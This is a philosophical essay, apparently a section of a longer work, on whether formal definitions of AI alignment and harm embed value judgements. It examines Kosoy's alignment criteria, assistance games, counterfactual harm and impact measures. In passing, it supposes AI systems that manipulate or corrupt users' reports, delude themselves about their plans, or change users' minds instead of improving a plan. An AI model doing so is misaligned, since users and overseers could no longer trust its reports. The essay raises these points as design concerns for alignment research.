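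An AI that keeps either pair of probability and utilities together will buy the field. If it replaces her probability with its own, 0.6, its decision depends on which utilities it uses. It leaves the money in the bank under the first set, where the bank has an expected utility of 3 and the field 2, but buys the field under the second, where the field has 6 and the bank 3.24. The AI's decision therefore depends on how her preferences were divided into beliefs and values, even though her choices are equally consistent with both divisions. Criterion A avoids this problem because it uses her beliefs and values together. Kosoy makes a similar point in a note, suggesting that the product of utility and probability be recovered instead of each separately.

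This does not show that the user's beliefs are always the right ones to use. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* asks whose expectations a robot should use to compare policies, and warns that using the robot's own would give it a motive to delude itself into thinking its plan is good. If the robot used the user's beliefs instead, it might find it easier to change her mind than to improve the plan. Among human helpers, a trustee normally acts on her own judgement of the facts, whereas an assistant who places orders for a client acts on the client's. Both may serve the client faithfully, and which of them an aligned AI resembles depends partly on how much a helper should defer. The client's utility function over outcomes need not settle that, much as a ranking of goals did not settle whether integrity requires a goal that really is good.

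### Averages and worst cases

The instruction to maximise an expectation also belongs to the fixed part. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue against approaches that treat human preferences as basic, and identify several theses behind them. A descriptive thesis is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of preferences that a utility function can represent. A normative thesis is that rationality consists in maximising expected utility. The argument that the user should want an AI that meets Criterion A relies on the normative thesis.

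Kosoy lists the reliance on expected utility as a "nonproblem". She treats the theorems that derive expected utility from a few assumptions about rational preference as evidence for it, and gives more weight to how much successful theory other researchers have built on it. She allows departures from it when a concrete problem requires them, and her own work contains one.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. It is meant for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. A hypothesis can then be definite about some things and leave others completely open. For example, in one class of models in Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis predicts the results of only one recommended action in each situation. An agent compares its options by the worst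 expected value each has across the set of distributions.

This can change what counts as aligned. Suppose the user thinks only that the probability of the road is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The worst expected value of the field is 2, so the worst-case rule favours the bank. An AI that uses the midpoint, 0.7, buys the field. Her utilities and beliefs are the same under both rules, but the rules differ in how cautious they are when probabilities are vague, and people reasonably disagree about how cautious to be. Kosoy has conjectured that a set of axioms singles out the worst-case rule, which she says would largely answer doubts about whether it is correct. But those axioms would themselves be claims about how a rational agent ought to choose, so they would give reasons for an evaluative judgement without making it less evaluative.

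Since 2023 her group has mostly published learning theory of this kind. The newest paper, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describes AI alignment as a learning problem in which some agents, the AIs, try to act in the interests of others, their users, and each has only partial information about the rest. The problem it solves is much simpler. In each of *T* rounds a learner picks an option, an adversary picks a probability distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome and collects a reward. The learner's regret is

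R_T = T·V\* − E[total reward],

where V\* is the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, like √T. Ignoring those factors and a constant, that would be a shortfall of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. No learner can do better in the worst case except by such factors.

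The learner knows the reward function from the start, so the theorem covers learning about the world, not learning what users want. The reward must also be linear, r(x, y) = a·x + b·y, where x is the option and y the outcome. The numbers in a and b are open, but a linear reward cannot represent someone who likes a little salt in her soup but dislikes a lot of it. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of their case are NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm for them. The linearity assumption limits whose values could go into the placeholder, even though it is not a moral judgement.

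### The Hippocratic principle

Criterion A requires an AI to do nearly as well as possible. Kosoy has also proposed a weaker requirement, the Hippocratic principle. Informally, an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them on her own, in expectation by the user's beliefs. Her formula, slightly simplified, is:

E_ζ[(E[*V*(T) | user's policy] − E[*V*(T) | AI's policy])⁺] ≤ ε, for every T.

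T is an event that marks when to measure the result, and *V*(T) is how good things are then from the user's point of view. The expression in round brackets is how much better the user would have done alone in a given possible universe. The raised plus sign replaces negative numbers with 0. ζ is the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts from, and ε is a small number. The user's view therefore enters the formula through *V*, while the outer average uses the AI's prior. Kosoy's first account of the principle included this formula and a method for satisfying it. She later wrote that this account was not entirely right and linked to a better version.

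The plus sign makes the principle stricter than a ban on doing worse on average. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the user alone would reach a value of 5 in each. An AI that reaches 15 in one and 3 in the other raises the average from 5 to 9. The formula ignores the gain and averages the losses, 0 and 2, which gives 1, so the AI fails if ε is 0.1. People also disagree about how far gains should make up for losses, and the plus sign builds one answer into the principle.

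The default is the user's own policy. Kosoy chooses it because a user who is deciding whether to run a Hippocratic AI could instead keep thinking about other designs without it, and the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good. This reason is sensible and doesn't rely on a moral view about what helpers owe people, but it ignores the AI's omissions. Suppose a user who lives alone would forget to take her heart pills. An AI that could remind her and doesn't is no worse than the default, so it meets the principle. Most people would call a nurse who behaved this way negligent, because they compare the nurse with what a nurse ought to do. In Kosoy's design the principle is only a constraint, and the AI otherwise maximises the user's expected utility, so it would have a reason to remind her. The gap would matter if someone used the principle as a complete definition of harmlessness.

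The default also guarantees that the AI can comply. The user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and at every step the AI either acts or hands control to the user. An AI that always handed over control would trivially satisfy the principle but be useless. To be useful, it can consider only actions the user might have taken and prefer those after which she would report better prospects. It may then favour actions that corrupt her reports. If she has at most a 1 per cent chance of doing something that would make her reports falsely optimistic, an AI that draws five actions from her policy and picks the most promising has at most a 5 per cent chance of doing it. Kosoy stipulates that a corrupted report, for example from a user whom the AI has manipulated, counts as a failure. But "manipulated" is a thick word, and the method relies on it before anyone has supplied the user's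 values.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains an earlier version of delegation, meant to keep a learning system out of traps. It assumes that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action, and it restricts the AI to actions the AI is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation. Kosoy sometimes glosses "trap" as an irreversible change, which sounds purely descriptive, but Byrnes quotes a definition of hers that makes a trap a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Regret is the difference between the score achieved and the best possible score, so nobody can identify traps in this sense without knowing what the score rewards. Boiling an egg is irreversible, but it is not a trap for someone who wanted it boiled. "Trap" therefore contains an embedded evaluation of the kind that Elstein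 and Hurka found in "courageous", and the formal definition handles it correctly by referring to a reward function that it leaves open.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Criterion A does not specify where *U* and β come from. Kosoy's proposal for obtaining them is Physicalist Superimitation, a still informal design for an AI that works out who its user is and what she wants. "Superimitation" is her word for taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. In its simplest version, the AI does the following for each hypothesis about the universe:

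1. It finds all the agents.
2. It identifies the user among them.
3. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
4. It infers the user's utility function.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility of the user in each one. Kosoy presents these as parts of a specification and does not ask whether each one contains a value judgement.

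To find agents, she combines a theory of which computations the universe is running with a measure of how far a policy amounts to pursuing a goal. The measure has to exclude contrived cases, because any behaviour, even a rock's, can be described as maximising a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A policy scores highly only if it is good at achieving some goal that takes much less information to describe than the policy itself. This seems to be a value-free use of "agent", since a high score does not imply that the goal ought to be achieved.

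The measure comes in degrees, though, so someone has to choose a threshold. A person with advanced dementia might not pursue any goal consistently enough to meet it. That result does not wrong her if the measure is used only to predict behaviour, but it would become a judgement about her standing if anyone used the threshold to decide whose wishes count.

#### Who counts as the user

The agents in a hypothesis could include the AI's own descendants, other AIs, aliens, animals and people who died long ago. Kosoy says we don't want the AI to serve all of these. She assumes for simplicity that it should serve a single living human, the user, and proposes to identify the user by how they and the AI affect each other. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs. It can see much of what the user does, for instance through a camera. In the AI's early history, it and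 the user therefore affect each other more quickly and directly than it and anyone else do.

The test uses only causal terms, and someone with no interest in the user's welfare could apply it. But the closeness of a causal loop is no reason to serve the person in it. Kosoy chose the test because it selects the person she had already decided the AI should serve. Designers who wanted the AI to serve everyone in the building would have looked for a different test, and the causal facts would have given them no reason to prefer either test.

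*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* asks whom an AI should be aligned to, because the "we" in "AI that does what we want" is not one thing. Criterion A answers this in part by defining alignment with a particular user, just as the simple definition of harm in the garden example defined harm to P. Suppose the user is a landlord who wants his tenants out, and the AI finds him a cheap way to evict them. The tenants can agree that the AI is aligned with the landlord without taking a position on whether anyone should have built it. People make a value judgement when they call the AI "aligned" without saying with whom, and also when they build it, because a working system has to serve somebody. Kosoy leaves groups of users "as an exercise to the reader" and speculates that the AI might itself arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

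The AI discards hypotheses with no user, or with several, because it needs one utility function per hypothesis and these don't supply one. But it does so without any evidence that they are false. Suppose a technician is standing in the doorway when the AI starts up, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.4 to hypotheses on which both he and the person at the desk pass the test for being the user. It will choose its policy without considering what happens to either of them if those hypotheses are true. The AI could instead count both people's utilities, or hand back control until someone clarifies who the user is. Dropping the hypotheses accepts a risk on behalf of both people, which isn't apparent from the wording of the rule.

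#### Only the user's past

Inferring a utility function from a policy is itself difficult, and Kosoy's method depends on unproved conjectures about that inference. She also has to decide which part of the user's life to infer it from. If the AI served whatever the user comes to want, it would have an incentive to make the user easier to satisfy. Kosoy therefore has the AI imitate only the user's past, up to the point where it begins to influence the user. She thinks this loses little because the framework treats an agent as a program, and knowing the program means knowing what the user would do in any situation, including unfamiliar ones.

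The cut-off is defined causally, but the reason for choosing it is evaluative. The rule excludes all of the AI's influence on a person's values, good and bad. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* would allow some of this influence. Its author wants to keep revising their own values with help from a superintelligence that supplies accurate data and valid inferences, as long as the revisions do not result from manipulation. In a discussion about values, both sides should be about equally likely to change their minds.

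Kosoy could reply that the user's program already includes how she would respond to good data and good arguments, so the AI can take her better-informed views into account without talking to her. This reply is strong if her values stay fixed and only her beliefs change, but weaker if arguments can change what she ultimately cares about. The program also includes how she would respond to flattery, exhaustion and threats, and somebody would have to specify which of these hypothetical responses reveal her values. The cut-off prevents the AI from acting on her to change her values, but it does not distinguish good influences from bad ones.

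It also gives much more weight to earlier influences than to the AI's. Suppose a user joined a cult the year before the AI started up and would have left it the year after. The cult's effect on her counts in full, but nothing she learned from talking to the AI counts. A designer might accept this because an AI that could rewrite its user is far more dangerous than a cult. But comparing those dangers is a judgement made before anyone knows the user's values, some of which may be about how she wants her values to change.

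#### Adding up different possible users

The final choice of policy depends on adding utilities across hypotheses, which may contain different users. This is a problem because utility numbers have no natural scale. If a user doubled all of hers, she would still make the same choices, even between gambles.

In the garden example, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the user. On the first, she rates the shaded garden 8 and the sunny garden 3. On the second, she rates them 3 and 7. Keeping the tree has an expected utility of 5.5 and felling it 5, so the AI keeps it. Doubling the second pair of ratings to 6 and 14 doesn't change the preferences they represent, but keeping the tree now has an expected utility of 7 and felling it 8.5, so the AI fells it. Whoever chooses the scale therefore determines how much weight each possible user's preferences get in the AI's decision.

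Kosoy says that adding utilities is probably not the best way to combine preferences, though her reason is that it does not allow certain kinds of trade between agents, not that it depends on scale. She suggests adding a bargaining stage. The AI would also infer each possible user's prior, and then choose a policy by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement. If the outcome without agreement is fixed, multiplying one party's utilities by 10 multiplies every such product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But Kosoy takes that outcome to be the policy chosen at the earlier stage by adding utilities, so the choice of scale can still affect the result by changing it.

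CORAL has not abandoned this design. In the funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls it one candidate for a protocol that her group could prove effective under clear assumptions.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a simpler formal model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is the standard example of an assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn more from what the human does.

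In Criterion A, the person writing the definition leaves *U* open, but an AI that met the criterion might know *U* from the start. An assistance game also models the machine's uncertainty about *U*, which changes how the machine should act. For example, a robot that is unsure whether its owner prefers speed or neatness may do better to watch her lay a table before acting. By contrast, Kosoy points out that the imitator in her scheme knows the user's whole policy in advance.

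The basic game has no second placeholder for beliefs. Both players see the state of the world and know how likely each action is to lead to each result, so the user and the machine could not assign different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.7, to the same claim about the road. This makes the model easier to analyse but removes the question of whether the machine should act on the user's beliefs or its own.

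The designer still has to choose the possible values of θ. Suppose θ records how much the owner values speed compared with neatness. She also minds the robot reading her letters when it tidies the desk, but no value of θ represents this. Even if the robot watched her snatch letters away for years, it would only revise its estimate of how she trades speed against neatness, because a value that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

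The set of possibilities for θ can be made richer, but it can't usefully include every way of assigning rewards to states and actions, because with a set that large the robot would have to learn about each case separately and would have little basis for predicting new ones. Choosing a useful set in between requires some idea of what people tend to care about. Assistance games therefore satisfy the requirement that someone can supply the values separately, since the human does so by acting, but they do less well on the requirement that the designer can choose the fixed part before knowing those values.

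### What "aligned" and "safe" presuppose

Kosoy calls alignment "fundamentally a normative problem" and describes "aligned", "good" and "safe" as value-laden concepts. She says they make sense only within a model in which we have more or less well-defined values.

She makes the remark in answer to people who object that humans are too irrational or incoherent to have utility functions. She argues that these critics cannot consistently ask which AI designs are safe, because in asking this they assume that some outcomes are better for us than others. She compares the model to the idea of the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can usually talk about without trouble even though it isn't exactly clear which particles belong to the sun.

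This agrees with the first of the three claims about separation, that what falls under the concept depends on values. Kosoy does not discuss thick concepts, and the remark leaves open whether values also shape the fixed part. Under Criterion A, once *U* and β are in place, whether an AI is aligned with a given user is a mathematical question that even someone who despised the user could answer. The remaining evaluation is in the argument for the criterion, which depends on which AI it would be rational for the user to choose. "Rational" is a thin evaluative term here, and it applies to the user's choice rather than to anything the AI brings about.

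Her argument also moves quickly from having values to having a utility function. Someone might be sure that cruelty is worse than rudeness, and have firm views about many particular cases, without having a complete ranking of outcomes. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says that values "could be formalized as a utility function", and that human values are complicated and specific, including love, friendship and beauty as we subjectively understand it. Calling these things values does not show that numbers can represent them. She does not think that philosophical argument alone can settle the question. She begins with the simplest model, a single agent with a single utility function, and would give it up only once researchers understand it well and it is clearly inadequate.

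That is a reasonable way to do research, but the comparison with the sun understates the difficulty. Astronomers can ignore the sun's fuzzy boundary because including or leaving out a few particles barely moves its centre of mass. The corresponding condition for alignment would be that all the utility functions that fit a person about equally well lead to nearly the same policies. The field example is a small counterexample, since two descriptions fitted the user's choices perfectly but led to opposite decisions once the AI substituted its own probability. Kosoy herself argues elsewhere in the survey that alignment is a small target, so a design that leaves out any significant aspect of agency is likely to miss it.

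## Defining harm and side effects relative to someone's values

A definition of harm is narrower than a definition of alignment, since it only has to specify when something leaves a person worse off. "Harm" is a mildly thick word. It describes an event as making someone's life go worse, and people who call an action harmful usually mean to criticise it, although a falling branch can harm a walker when nobody is to blame. "Worse" is an embedded evaluation, like "good" in the analysis of courage, and a formal definition can leave it open by replacing it with the person's utility function.

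### Utility lost against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. On that account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. Their version measures how well off she is with a utility function, and it compares what happened with a default action that need not be inaction. For the question whether a medicine is harmful, the default might be a placebo. For the question whether a doctor was negligent, it might be standard clinical practice. If one knows all the relevant facts, the definition comes to

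h = max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)).

*U*(actual) is the person's utility given what the agent did, and *U*(default) is what it would have been under the default action. When the result of the default action is uncertain, h is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probability given what actually happened. As in Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, negative numbers become 0, so an action that leaves someone better off has a harm of 0.

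Suppose a doctor gives a sedative to a patient with a crushed hand. It leaves her with pain of 2 and alertness of 3, each on a scale from 0 to 10. With no treatment, she would have had pain of 8 and alertness of 9. A nerve block, an injection that numbs only the arm, would have left her with pain of 1 and alertness of 9. One patient might care only about pain, so that *U*₁ = −pain. Another might also value alertness, so that *U*₂ = alertness − pain/2.

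| Option | Pain | Alertness | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| No treatment | 8 | 9 | −8 | 5 |
| Nerve block | 1 | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |

If the default is no treatment, the sedative does no harm to the first patient and a harm of 3 to the second. If the default is the nerve block, the harms are 1 and 6.5.

The placeholder allows for the difference between the two patients but not between the two defaults. The utilities do not determine which default to use, just as they did not in the case of the neighbour who broke a promise to cut down a tree.

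Richens and colleagues want a measure of this kind because treatments with the same survival rate can differ in a way that doctors care about. Suppose that half the patients with some disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, but half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, while none of those who die after Treatment 1 would have. If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

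To take harm into account, an agent maximises *U* − λh instead of *U*, where λ, called harm aversion, is the extra weight given to harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. λ is also evaluative, because two patients could agree about how bad every symptom is and still disagree about how much worse it is to get a symptom from the drug than from the disease.

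### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use a default, but theirs is a level of utility, *d*, rather than an action. On their definition, slightly simplified, an action harms a person if and only if:

1. her utility is lower than *d*; and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

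They usually take the utility function to be the person's own, but they don't insist on it. For example, they suggest that one might use the parent's utility function to decide whether a parent harms a child by refusing her ice cream.

The word "caused" lets the definition handle cases that a simple comparison of outcomes with and without an event gets wrong. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the simple comparison implies that it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay fixed while the action changes. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Whether judgements of cause are free of norms is a separate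 question.

The same three authors give harm a size in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). For each better outcome that meets the second condition, they calculate

max(0, min(*d*, *U*(alternative)) − *U*(actual)),

and the harm is the largest result. If *d* is the utility of no treatment, or of the nerve block, this gives the same four numbers for the sedative as before. But *d* can also be a level that no action would have reached. Suppose the second patient's default is no pain and full alertness, which has a utility of 10. The sedative's harm is still 6.5, because the best anyone could have done for her was the nerve block. If the clinic has nobody who can give a nerve block, the harm falls to 3, and for the first patient it falls to 0 however high her default is.

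The two groups disagree about the treatments for the fatal disease. Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. They find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. If the treatments' effects are independent, four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die after Treatment 1 would have lived with Treatment 2. All the deaths after Treatment 2 count as harm, because that treatment kills those patients before the disease can.

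Beckers and colleagues also object that, if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so treating nobody would be preferable to Treatment 2. This follows if the doctor aims only to minimise harm. But an agent that maximises *U* − λh scores no treatment at 0.5 and Treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it prefers no treatment only if λ is greater than 3. This is a weak defence, because Richens and colleagues use λ values of 10 and 100 in their drug example and consider a fairly large λ appropriate in medicine.

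Richens and colleagues reply that the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. A sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer swum out, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But this second sharpshooter did not in fact fire, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Holding a fact fixed in this way gave the right answer about Batman but gives the wrong one here. The definition allows it because it requires only that some choice of fixed facts produce this result.

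### Where the default comes from

Both groups discuss a man who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say that the man failed to benefit him rather than harmed him. Under both definitions, the man does no harm if the default is that the friend gets no clubs.

Each group then changes the story. Richens and colleagues make the owner of the clubs a clerk in a golf shop and the other person a customer who has already paid. Beckers and colleagues make the owner a professional golfer who has bought his caddy a new set at the start of every season. In both versions, the default is now that the owner hands over the clubs, and keeping them is harmful. The utilities can stay the same, with 1 for having the clubs and 0 for not having them, but the clerk now has an obligation to the customer, and the caddy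 has come to expect the gift.

Custom can also set the default. Beckers and colleagues think that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The default can also depend on what a person is used to. In one of their medical examples, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would either cure her (utility 1) or, with a small probability *p*, kill her (utility 0). If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful. If she has been on the drug for years and is used to it, the default might be 0.5, in which case the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*.

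What diners usually tip is a descriptive fact, since anthropologists with no opinion about tipping could establish it. But that does not make custom the right default for judging harm. If a restaurant has always paid its women less than its men, a default based on custom would imply that the lower wage harms nobody. Most people would instead use what the women ought to earn as the default, which shows that they accepted custom for tips only because they had no objection to the tipping custom.

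The default is therefore a description, but choosing it usually requires a value judgement. Choosing the nerve block over no treatment as the default, for example, normally requires a judgement about what the clinic should have done. Once somebody has made that choice, the default is just "a pain of 1 and an alertness of 9", and calculating the harm requires no further judgement of that kind.

Both groups acknowledge that their definitions depend on a default. Richens and colleagues treat it as an input that the practitioner supplies, and compare it with the control treatment in a medical trial. The definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine which control to use, and "Was this harmful?" is ambiguous without a default, just as "Was this effective?" is ambiguous without a control. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and call this flexibility a feature.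 On their view, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may be disagreeing about the default, *d*. Both groups in effect add a second placeholder, though neither uses the term. Unlike *U*, it can't be filled by finding out what the person prefers, because the friend prefers having the golf clubs in every version of the story.

The comparison with medical trials is only partly convincing. Researchers can run one trial against a placebo and another against the best existing drug to answer different questions, but a court deciding whether the clinic harmed the patient needs one answer. If an expert witness reports a harm of 0 compared with no treatment and 1 compared with a nerve block, the judge still has to decide what the clinic owed the patient, which was probably already the difficult part of the case.

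The default also cannot simply be whatever the agent had a duty to do. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor whose prescription causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is what clinical guidelines require, and the doctor followed them, he took the default action and so did no harm, which is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks about this patient wants to know what the drug did to her, so the default should be no treatment. But when a doctor neglects the guidelines and a patient dies, they use the guidelines as the default. The appropriate default therefore depends partly on why someone is asking. This would fit well with Väyrynen's account of "selfish", on which context supplies a standard that the word's meaning leaves open, though neither group draws the connection.

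#### Choosing the default to get the verdict

A second placeholder is useful only if people can fill it without first deciding what counts as harm. They can in the golf shop, where the customer's receipt settles what he is owed, but other cases are less clear. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals $100 from him through his credit card, and Eve gives him $100 out of pity. Richens and colleagues point out that if Bob's default is the $1 he started with, he is not below it, so Alice did no harm under the rival definition. A harm of 100 requires a default of $101 or more, and the only apparent reason to choose such a default is that it gives the right answer.

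Their own definition has a similar weakness. In its fuller version, a practitioner can choose to count only some of the causal paths by which an action affects a person. They use this to separate two stories:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2.
- Alice shoots Bob dead, painlessly, because Eve is about to torture him to death.

The two stories have the same causal structure and the same utilities, which are 1 for what happened, 0 if Alice had held back, and 2 if neither woman had done anything to Bob. Richens and colleagues think that Alice intuitively harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. They therefore measure the harm of the theft by its direct effect alone, which gives 1, and the harm of the shot by its total effect, which gives 0. They use the total effect for the shot because they consider it the "morally relevant" harm in that story.

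No rule F that takes only the causal structure and Bob's utilities as inputs could give different verdicts on these stories. One could add Alice's motive to the description, since she shot Bob to spare him and robbed him to enrich herself. But the rule would then have to specify which motives make the total effect the relevant one, and the natural answer is good motives. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single answer to whether Alice harmed Bob, and that the direct harm of the shot is real. But a practitioner who needs to know which harm matters has to make a moral judgement that the inputs do not contain. Beckers and colleagues object that this choice of paths lets a modeller tailor the results.

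Beckers and colleagues' own definition leaves the modeller to choose which alternatives to include. In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in front of it and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. If those were the only options, steering into the fence harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm requires an alternative that would have been no worse. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If that option belongs in the model, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer had programmed the car to treat an alert as useless at such short notice. If the model should include only the options that the manufacturer recognises, the manufacturer can make its cars count as less harmful by limiting what they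 can do. The analysis locates this disagreement precisely, as Beckers and colleagues intend, but doesn't resolve it.

#### Defaults for a narrow purpose

The default is easier to justify when a definition has a single purpose. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns software that gives an expert a short list of answers to choose from. The default is the expert's answer without the software, so the software can do harm only when the expert would have been right alone. Few people would argue for a different default, since the decision is whether to give experts the software. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to use observations of an AI's behaviour to put approximate limits on the harm it expects from a decision, but somebody still has to specify the baseline decision.

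*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a fixed default. For any two actions, it counts the people who would do worse under the one that does better on average. Each pair has its own harm rate, so a designer who wants to keep harm below 5 per cent must still decide which pairs the limit applies to.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses an imaginary example to show that comparing options in pairs can also go wrong. Its default is the current standard of care, which changes as medicine does. The example ranks six outcomes for patients with latent tuberculosis, from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). With no treatment, one-sixth of patients end up at 1 and the rest at 4. On strong antibiotics, half end up at 2 and half at 5. On weak antibiotics, five-sixths end up at 3 and one-sixth at 6.

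At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so a hospital that switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm will adopt them. At least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the hospital will then switch to those. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it is better to define harm as a fall in expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking.

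Their example shows that the hospital shouldn't count patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, but it doesn't show that every counterfactual measure has this problem. Richens and colleagues measure the size of each loss, and they prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's. So a hospital that switched treatments only when expected benefit at least equaled expected harm could never move to one with lower expected utility, however often its default changed.

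### Side effects and value-laden categories

To try to avoid these choices, designers might ask an AI to do its task and change nothing else of importance, rather than to avoid harm. Arbital's *Value-laden*, an article in an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment, argues that judging what is important still depends on human values. It calls a category value-laden if an agent could not reliably tell what belongs to it without a lot of complicated information about human goals.

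Suppose an AI's cure for cancer raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent. Probably nobody will mind. If the cure instead raises her serotonin by 5 per cent and noticeably changes her moods, she may mind a great deal. An AI could know all the chemistry of both changes without knowing that only the second is important. Arbital's *AI alignment* uses the term "Humean degrees of freedom" for the ways in which a concept's borders depend on our values. The name refers to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be.

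"Poison" is another of Arbital's examples. An AI could predict exactly what a substance does to the human body without knowing whether to call it a poison, and people disagree about whether vodka is one. Arbital suggests that the word means something like a substance that produces low utility when someone takes it. This definition embeds an evaluation, with "utility" as the placeholder. But it is too broad, because a sleeping pill taken on the morning of an exam produces low utility and isn't a poison. The definition also needs to mention damage to the body, and what counts as damage depends on values too.

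Value-laden categories are also hard to extend to new cases. Arbital gives the example of programmers who train an AI to recognise people. They label Alice, Bob and Carol as people and rocks and shoes as non-people, but never think of a brain frozen in the hope that it can be revived. On most simple measures, the frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice. But someone who wants to protect thinking beings would treat it as a person until there is evidence that it isn't one. A definition of harm depends on whether the brain counts as a person, because one has to decide who can be harmed before looking for their utility functions.

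Arbital does not discuss thick concepts, but this is close to McDowell's premise about outsiders. The conclusion is weaker than shapelessness. Arbital describes the border of "important impact" as irregular, so a value-free description of it would be very long, whereas a shapeless concept would have no such description of any length. The article also allows that if humans had a utility function, the important variables would be the ones that affect it. An AI that knew the function could identify them, so the concept factors. The article argues that the function contains a great deal of information, and that people underestimate how much because their own values make "important" seem simple.

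### Measuring impact without values

Arbital suggests asking the AI to keep all its side effects small, whether or not they matter, and to check with a human operator about any that remain. "Any impact" may be far easier to define than the impacts people care about, even though it includes them and much else. The article compares it with a library of every possible book, which takes less information to specify than a library containing one particular book.

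In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability. It penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, which is another name for a default. In the simplest version, where a state is either reachable or not, the penalty is

(states reachable from the baseline but no longer reachable) / (all states).

Suppose a room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a dry leaf, which is whole or crushed. The room has four possible states, all reachable at first. Breaking the vase rules out the two states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Crushing the leaf also rules out two states and has the same penalty. Moving the vase to another shelf would have no penalty, since the AI could move it back.

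The formula contains no utility function, so it treats a vase and a leaf alike. The penalty also depends on how the states are described. If the description distinguishes ten parts of the leaf, each whole or crushed, there are 2,048 states. Crushing the whole leaf then leaves only two of them reachable, for a penalty of 0.999, while the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5. Nobody would choose that description, because nobody cares about the parts of a dry leaf. A designer could fix the problem by using a coarser description or giving some states more weight, but either way she would be deciding which differences matter.

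A defender can answer that the measure is meant to be overcautious. An AI that avoids crushing leaves as carefully as it avoids breaking vases will take longer to cross the room, but the extra caution may be worth the delay. This answer is reasonable for a household robot but weaker for the cancer cure, which changes thousands of quantities in the patient's body. The AI cannot keep them all fixed and still cure her, and a human operator cannot check each one. Somebody has to decide which changes the operator should see first, and ranking them by size would put the change in thyroid hormone next to the change in serotonin.

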